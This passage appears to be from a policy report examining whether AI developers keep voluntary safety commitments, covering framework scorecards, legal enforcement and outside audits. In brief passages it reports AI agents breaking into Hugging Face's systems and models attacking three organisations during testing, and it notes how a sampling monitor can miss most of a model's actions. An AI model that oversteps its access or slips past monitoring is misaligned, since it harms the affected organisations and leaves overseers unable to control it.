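- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would tolerate. OpenAI describes the size of a severe harm in deaths and dollars, for example, but not how likely such a harm would have to be before the company considered it unacceptable.
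- **Sufficient safeguards.** No company gives a meaningful numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. The difficulty of judging Astra's safeguards would therefore arise with any of these companies' models.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against a model that escapes human control was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do.
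- **Independent checks inside the company.** Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most name no executive with responsibility for risk.

Vague wording accounts for many of the low scores. In its framework, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", so it could keep running a dangerous system without breaking that commitment. On the security of its models, xAI says only that it has put appropriate standards in place, whereas Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names the encryption standards it uses. Outsiders with access could check Amazon's statements, but xAI's is too vague to check. Amazon scored 74% on this criterion and xAI scored zero.

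The researchers discuss their method's weaknesses. They gave credit for having a provision, even a poor one, so a company could score well with a threshold that no model would ever reach. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

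The scores also go out of date quickly, so the company with the best framework in the study may no longer have the best one. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

### What expert graders add

A checklist doesn't show whether a threshold is well chosen or useless, so some organisations ask experts for an overall judgement. The most prominent example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire sent to all nine companies,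 five of which answered.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade, from A+ to F, in the areas they knew. They used a common description of what each grade meant but could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade. The table shows the results beside the SaferAI researchers' scores.

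| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
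| Mistral | F | F | No framework |

The two rankings of frameworks are similar, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index. The panel did its own grading, but from much the same material, so if SaferAI missed or misread a passage, the panel may have repeated the mistake.

The reviewers' comments show the value of expert judgement. They praised Meta's analysis of how attacks might happen, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause.

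But letting experts choose the weights makes the grades hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks, yet each received a D- for safety frameworks, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and got a D, only one step higher. A reader who sees just the letters would think the three companies had done similar things. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed.

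A developer's ranking can also depend on what the grader measures. The SaferAI researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They point out that AI Lab Watch, another project that rated developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked beyond the frameworks to each company's wider safety work, including research.

The institute that awards these grades also campaigns, and its view of how dangerous AI is affects what it measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A developer could assess its models very carefully and still score badly on both.

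The institute's opinions probably matter most in the area it calls existential safety, where six of the nine companies received an F and none did better than a D+. Somebody who thinks human extinction from AI is very unlikely would grade companies' plans for preventing it differently. The institute's opinions matter less in the framework grades, because whether Mistral has published a framework is a question of fact. The institute also took sensible precautions by choosing experts without conflicts of interest, leaving all the scoring to them, and publishing the evidence they used. It's reasonable to rely on that evidence and on large differences between companies, but to treat a difference of one grade with caution.

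Changes in grades over time call for the same caution. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, although the index's text still lists a C+. Its average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Since the previous edition, the panel had gained a member and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Either change could have moved the average by a few hundredths of a point even if OpenAI had done nothing differently.

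### What companies can show they have done

The most systematic study of developers' conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It examined all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the text's own wording, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

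Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got one point on a question if its documents showed it had done what the question described, and zero if the researchers found no such documents.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The results describe the companies as they were two years ago, before most of them had published a safety framework. They broadly agree with MIT Technology Review's findings from July 2024, when it asked the first seven signatories what they had done and six replied.

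A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would have scored zero on security.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports work out at 17%.) Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since the description could help thieves. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. But at least one company published evidence on each of the three questions about security, which suggests that the others could have said more without helping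 thieves.

Other scores were too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The average of 53% therefore contains errors in both directions, and it's hard to say which are larger.

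The commitments that matter most for severe risk were among those with the least public evidence of compliance. All sixteen companies had published information about what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public safety information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

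The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment offer some evidence for 2026. They cover the tests companies have carried out, not the promises in their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. All three tested versions of their models without the usual refusals and brought in outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Mistral and Z.ai, although both companies had promised at Seoul to assess their frontier models before deployment.

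Even the leading companies' testing had gaps. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who attempt it using the model with others who attempt it without. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work. A company that tests in this order can still meet a commitment to assess a model before public release, but it learns late about dangers the model poses to its own systems.

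Grok 4 looks more like a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results. The framework was still a draft then, five months after the Seoul deadline. It contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

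xAI might argue that a draft didn't bind it, but it was xAI that had failed to finish the document on time. The company also gave a more favourable account of itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded in November that xAI had substantially implemented its framework, on the strength of the company's answer to a questionnaire. For Google DeepMind and Meta, which scored higher on their frameworks, the same document described the extent of implementation as unclear. A company can improve its rating in such an exercise by making a confident claim that nobody checks. In 2026 xAI didn't return the questionnaire at all.

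### Whether the commitments made the difference

These scores don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI tested its models for dangerous abilities before the White House asked it to, and it published a system card with GPT-4 four months before the announcement. Both count towards its 83%, but the commitments can't have caused it to start either practice.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain such a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, the White House first invited companies that were already doing most of what it asked, and their high scores reflect that selection more than the effect of signing.

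The dates of the safety frameworks are better evidence of an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 and noted that over half had announced theirs that year. All but NVIDIA's were on METR's list by mid-March. If the two counts cover the same twelve companies, at least six of them announced a framework in the first ten or eleven weeks of 2025, around the Seoul deadline. The deadline very likely had some influence on that timing.

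The deadline therefore probably led several companies to publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have, and perhaps led some to write one at all. But the publication dates don't show whether companies changed their practices, because a framework could describe what a company already did, or new practices it did not follow.

To find out whether the commitments changed companies' conduct, researchers could use archived web pages to score signatories and similar developers that didn't sign, both before and after the signing. Suppose the signatories' average score rose from 30% to 53%, a gain of 23 points, while the non-signatories' average rose from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15. The commitments would then account for only about eight points of the signatories' gain.

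That calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is doubtful when companies choose whether to sign. With so few developers to compare, only a large effect could be distinguished from chance. If companies that didn't sign copy the signatories' practices, the comparison will understate the commitments' effect. And if it relies on public documents, companies may appear safer only because they disclose more.

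Comparing practices within one company would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could check whether spending and staff grew faster for a practice the company promised, such as outside red-teaming, than for a similar one it didn't promise, such as human uplift trials. The company's size, wealth and general attitude to safety would affect both practices. Researchers would need dated internal budgets and test records, and minutes of the meetings where managers decided whether to release a model. The most valuable finding would be a decision that managers changed because somebody pointed to the commitment.

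It would be much easier to tell whether a commitment changed what a company did if companies recorded their starting point. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories report, six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment and whether this differs from what they would have done anyway. A company's own answer to the second question is weak evidence, since it has an incentive to credit the commitment. It would be stronger evidence if the company had written down, on the day it signed, which tests it already ran and which it had planned. The developers that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 could still do this, because they have not yet built the common reporting format they promised.

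## What happens to a developer that breaks a commitment?

None of the joint commitments contains a penalty or sets up a body to hear complaints, and most have no procedure for determining whether a signatory has broken a commitment. Seoul signatories publish accounts of how they are carrying out the commitments, but nobody is assigned to rule on those accounts. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the US Joint Commitment, which President Trump called "morally binding".

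The commitments are hard to enforce as contracts, because courts generally require the other side to have given something in return for a promise, and the companies received no payment or legal right for signing. A developer that breaks a commitment therefore faces consequences only if it has also broken some other law, or if someone whose cooperation it needs decides to penalise it. By early December 2026 American authorities had opened an inquiry and filed several lawsuits, but there were no reports of a court penalising a developer for breaking a safety commitment.

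### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can enforce it, so customers and rivals can't sue under it. Under the policy on deception that the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show that:

1. the company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead;
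2. a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been misled; and
3. the statement was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but for a first offence it can usually get only an order telling the company to stop, and the company faces fines if it disobeys. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled the case in 2012 with an order, then fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order.

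In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the US Joint Commitment could work in a similar way. Because the companies made their promises in public, the FTC could act if they broke them, giving the government some enforcement power without detailed rules. But Cato also asked who would decide whether a company's internal controls were "robust", the word the signatories had agreed on. Without a clear definition of the term, the FTC will struggle to prove that a company with weak controls made a false statement.

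A more specific promise gives the FTC a better chance. For example, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with its decision to pause only part of the work on Astra in August 2026. The FTC could easily show that OpenAI made the statement, but it would have more trouble showing that the statement was misleading. OpenAI could reply that failing to rule out Critical abilities is different from finding them, and point to the new controls it had announced. A company can also break a promise without having deceived anyone when it made it. The FTC's best argument would probably be that OpenAI left the text online as a description of its current practice after deciding to do something else.

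Materiality would also be hard to prove. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to buyers, but a company can rebut the presumption. OpenAI might argue that people choose a programming assistant for its price and quality, and that few have read the framework. A halt in development would mainly protect potential victims of a cyberattack, most of whom aren't OpenAI's customers. A bank that chose OpenAI partly because of its framework would be a more useful witness than an ordinary subscriber.

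A claim against a developer fails at the first step if the commitment is worded vaguely. For example, xAI says it "may" shut down a dangerous system, and almost nothing the company does could make that statement false.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by amending it first. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised.

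The policy in force in May 2025 contained no such promise, so it's hard to say that the release deceived a customer who had read it. In the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the document "our voluntary framework" and lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A reader of that list can hardly claim to have thought the terms were permanent.

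State consumer laws let more people sue, and the best-known case about a company's statements on its own conduct arose under California law. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike had claimed, for example, that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Kasky alleged that the statements were false, and he sued on behalf of the public without claiming to have been harmed himself.

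Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and that the constitutional right to free speech protected them. The California Supreme Court disagreed in 2002, by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers, and that false advertising law therefore applied. The US Supreme Court took up the case as *Nike v. Kasky* but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court ruled on whether the statements were true.

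The Californian ruling suggests that a developer can't avoid consumer law by presenting a system card as a contribution to scientific debate. But a campaigner could no longer bring a suit like Kasky's, because in 2004 California's voters limited such private claims to people who had lost money or property through the disputed conduct. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

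### The FTC inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents.

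On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI covering safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials are the most relevant to deception, because the FTC would need them to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that on 26 October the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives for the inquiry, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced a date for the testimony or any action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

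The FTC might never need to rely on a safety commitment to sue a developer. Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do. Such harm would be a reason to sue whether or not the company had published a safety framework.

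The states have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, theinnovationattorney notes that Florida law also lets the state hold executives personally liable if they directed or knowingly permitted deception.

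The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a campaign to present ChatGPT as trustworthy. That statement alone is weak support for a claim, since a company can value safety and still make a dangerous product. Florida also makes more specific allegations, including that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only a week and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer. The team responsible for testing for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed", according to Fox Business' account of the suit, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

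Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that it misled users about how adequate its safety testing was while weakening safeguards for revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, a far stricter condition than anything it promised at Seoul.

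These lawsuits are the closest so far to a case over a broken safety commitment, because they concern the gap between what a developer said about its testing and what it did. But most of the reported allegations are about advice to teenagers, encouragement of suicide and violence, and advertising. Press accounts of the suits do not mention a threshold that OpenAI ignored or a halt that its framework required. A win for the states would show that a developer can be held liable for false claims about safety, but it would remain uncertain whether a court would enforce a safety framework.

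### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over some statements that customers would find hard to challenge, and they will matter more as AI developers go public. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, with the sale reportedly planned for 16 November, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. OpenAI is also preparing to list, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

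Before it sells shares to the public, a company files a registration statement describing its business. People who buy shares in the offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if that document contains a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company knew. Statements made elsewhere, such as in a system card, fall under Rule 10b-5, which requires investors to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on what it said, and that this caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

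Two American cases show how much the wording matters. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had breached the company's ethics code. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code was "inherently aspirational" and did not promise that everyone would obey it. By contrast, after an explosion killed 29 Massey Energy miners in 2010, investors alleged that the company had published a false accident rate, and the case settled for $265 million.

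A safety framework that describes a developer's aims is more like Hewlett-Packard's code, while a system card with test scores is more like Massey's accident rate. By this comparison, a developer that misreported its model's refusal rate would be in much more legal danger than one that quietly ignored its promise to keep risk acceptable.

Warning investors about risks also protects a company. Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its IPO filing to risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It told investors it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). An investor who has read this can't easily claim to have believed that the safeguards would always work. The warning would protect Anthropic less if the company had already known of a failure and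 described it as only a possibility.

A filing can also make some promises firmer than others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, thezvi found that Anthropic stood by its pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but said it would slow development only if the whole industry did. An investor could check whether evaluators were working there. The condition on slowing down leaves Anthropic free to keep its pace if any major rival does.

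Securities law is also limited as a way to enforce safety commitments because investors sue over their own losses, so the share price has to fall when the truth comes out. If a breach endangers the public but raises profits, investors have no losses to claim unless it leads to a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban.

### Negligence

Someone harmed by a model can sue for negligence without showing that anyone believed a promise. The victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the harm. To decide what was reasonable, a court can look at what other companies in the industry do. If most leading developers test for help with cyberattacks before release, one that skips the test will find it hard to argue that testing is impractical, even if it never signed a commitment. Cato suggested that the Joint Commitment might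 come to bind non-signatories in this way, though it expected the courts to take time.

However, common practice is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If competition led every AI developer to cut its testing, a court could still find all of them careless, but the victim would have lost the easiest way to prove it.

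Vague commitments weaken a negligence claim because they don't establish a practice to compare the developer's conduct with. The Seoul text calls for testing "as appropriate", so a company that tests for three days and one that tests for three months have both followed it. Many courts accept a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat breaking them as negligence in itself, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to write weaker rules. A developer that relaxed its policy a month before an accident could also say that it had followed the policy, although the victim could argue that relaxing it was careless.

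Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A hospital whose systems failed in a cyberattack would have to show that the safeguard the developer left out would have stopped the attacker, who might have used another company's model instead. The connection is clearer when the developer's own agents do the damage. Duball reported that the claimants in a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face allege that OpenAI violated a Californian law on computer access and that its agents' autonomy is no excuse. OpenAI's safety commitments might help to show what precautions it knew about, but hacking law applies whether or not it made those commitments.

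### Customers, staff and the press

Customers have not visibly penalised developers over safety so far. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Its revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. The commentary considered this disappointing and blamed unpopular models, concerns about data retention and possibly seasonal effects. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, but any customers who left over safety were too few to stand out.

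A few large buyers might have more influence than millions of subscribers. The New Republic reported that two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If either made its contract conditional on Anthropic following a safety framework, that customer could sue for breach or take its business elsewhere if Anthropic broke the commitment.

Employees have more often supplied evidence than stopped a decision. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The employees didn't prevent the break-in, but the emails became public and made it harder for OpenAI to present it as unforeseeable.

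Journalists have a similar record. Obsolete's article prompted Anthropic to explain its position, but the company did not withdraw Claude Opus 4. Reporting can matter more once someone with legal powers uses it. Florida's lawyers supported their claims about Altman with a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. A damaged reputation may therefore harm a developer most when it leads to a lawsuit.

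### Pressure from governments

Officials can also press a developer without going to court. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the letter. OpenAI paused some training that summer but didn't attribute the pauses to the letter, so it's unclear whether the letter contributed to them.

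In Washington, a presidential task force that Ferguson co-chairs ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, Infobae reported. Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of their earlier reports. The European Commission may open formal cases against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Any such case would enforce a statute rather than a voluntary commitment.

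Export controls are potentially the most expensive sanction, because they could cut a developer off from its foreign customers without anyone having to prove deception. Cato asked whether the US government might use them to punish a breach of the Joint Commitment, and gave Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of controls acting as a market ban. It worried that officials could impose such sanctions "with little need for justification", and cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning.

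The threat may well make developers more anxious to please the administration. It would support a safety commitment only if officials used it predictably against companies that broke their promises, and not against companies that had annoyed them for other reasons. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, which is best placed to enforce a public promise.

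### Why enforcement can reward vagueness

Every legal claim based on a company's words is easier to bring if the words are precise. If OpenAI had promised that its models would refuse at least 95% of jailbreak attempts to get help with cyberattacks, releasing Astra would have broken the promise, because Astra refused 91.5% in OpenAI's test. A lawyer could have proved this from the system card. OpenAI actually promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, and the 91.5% figure doesn't prove that it broke that promise. A lawyer advising the company would prefer this vaguer wording, even though it makes the model's safety harder to judge.

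The same incentive to be vague applies across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon's detailed account of its security far above xAI's vague one, but if both companies had the same security failure, Amazon would be easier to sue. Even a progress report can be vague. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that doesn't show which ones it has met.

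Legal risk can also lead a company to publish less. After the California Supreme Court ruled against it, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and cut back its public statements on social issues. It resumed reporting in 2005, after the case ended. A developer could respond to a similar ruling by removing test results from its system cards, which would reduce its legal risk but leave the public less informed.

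Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting honest disclosure. In the late 1990s, American companies were reluctant to discuss whether their computers would handle the year 2000 because they feared being sued if they were wrong. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected statements made in good faith, but not those a company knew to be false. California took a similar approach in Senate Bill 53, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

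Such protection works best for test results and estimates, where an honest developer can easily be wrong. It should be narrower for promises about the developer's own conduct, since a company knows whether it ran a test or halted a training run. A broad exemption covering both would remove the grounds on which Cato hoped the FTC could act. Protecting honest mistakes also wouldn't give a company much reason to be specific if it could still use vague wording without penalty. To address this, lawmakers could protect only statements precise enough for an outsider to check. They could also require developers to announce any weakening of a framework some months before it takes effect, so that a company couldn't drop a promise the same week it would have had to keep it.

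## Can outside auditors check whether commitments are kept?

A court or regulator can act on a broken commitment only after someone discovers the breach. So far the evidence has mostly come from developers' announcements, their staff and journalists. For example, OpenAI itself disclosed that it paused only part of its work on Astra in August 2026. An auditor with access to a company's records could find breaches that the company hasn't announced, perhaps before they do any harm.

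### Testing a model and checking a company

An external evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company that built it follows its own rules. An evaluator could help establish whether Astra was Critical. An auditor checking whether OpenAI obeyed its rule on halting development would have to find out which training runs the company stopped, when it stopped them, and who allowed the rest to continue.

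Evaluators mainly need access to the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, along with technical information and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

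An auditor could do much of its work without access to the model. It needs dated test results, logs of training runs, minutes of the meetings where managers approved a release, and interviews with staff whom those managers didn't select. Companies may be more reluctant to allow this than to give access to a model, because the records can contain trade secrets. The records could also contain evidence that plaintiffs could use in court, and several states are already suing OpenAI.

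What the Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls a confirmatory assessment falls between testing and auditing. An outsider examines how a developer assessed its own risks and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read an unredacted copy of the report and a draft internal review, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. By 5 November 2026, METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

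In May 2026, METR (2026) released two versions of one of these reviews, and the second anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR explained the differences in an appendix, so readers could see where its opinion had changed. Reviews like this can expose weak reasoning in a risk assessment, but they don't show whether the company then did what it had promised.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outside reviews could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and give people inside and outside the companies more confidence that they do. The drawbacks are the expense, the risk of leaks and possible damage to a company's reputation. The paper sets out minimal and more ambitious options for who should do the review, what the reviewers should read and how much they should publish.

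*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give. The lowest grade is for a time-limited audit, and the highest is for continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, a company could advertise a two-day visit and a year-long investigation in the same words.

### The US Joint Commitment

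The American accord of 29 September 2026 was the first of the joint commitments to require an outside check on a company's controls. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each of the six companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
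2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The board committee could make a real difference at a company like OpenAI, where the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. An auditor who reports to independent directors can bring them findings that the chief executive would rather ignore.

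The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designs a monitor to check one in every hundred of a model's actions, and the monitor does so, the monitor is operating as intended even if the model misbehaves in the other ninety-nine. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also vague enough that a company could argue that outside tests of its models satisfy the requirement, even if no one examines how the company makes decisions.

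The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. CNA (2026) reported the dates that the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

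LaCasse, citing Semafor, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors could use that month to help write the standards, but they would then be judging companies against rules they helped write.

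The signatories haven't said what standard the auditors will use. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. The companies can also keep the results private. Accountants auditing a listed company, by contrast, apply published rules, and shareholders can read their opinion.

The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors, because this avoids the problems of government licensing. It also expects audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. But it asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action by the government. If so, companies would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

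### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

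Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the evaluators because they may also work for its rivals, though it may share details in important cases, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team also does not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows their work alongside that of METR and SecureBio at Anthropic.

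| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or legally privileged material; redactions |
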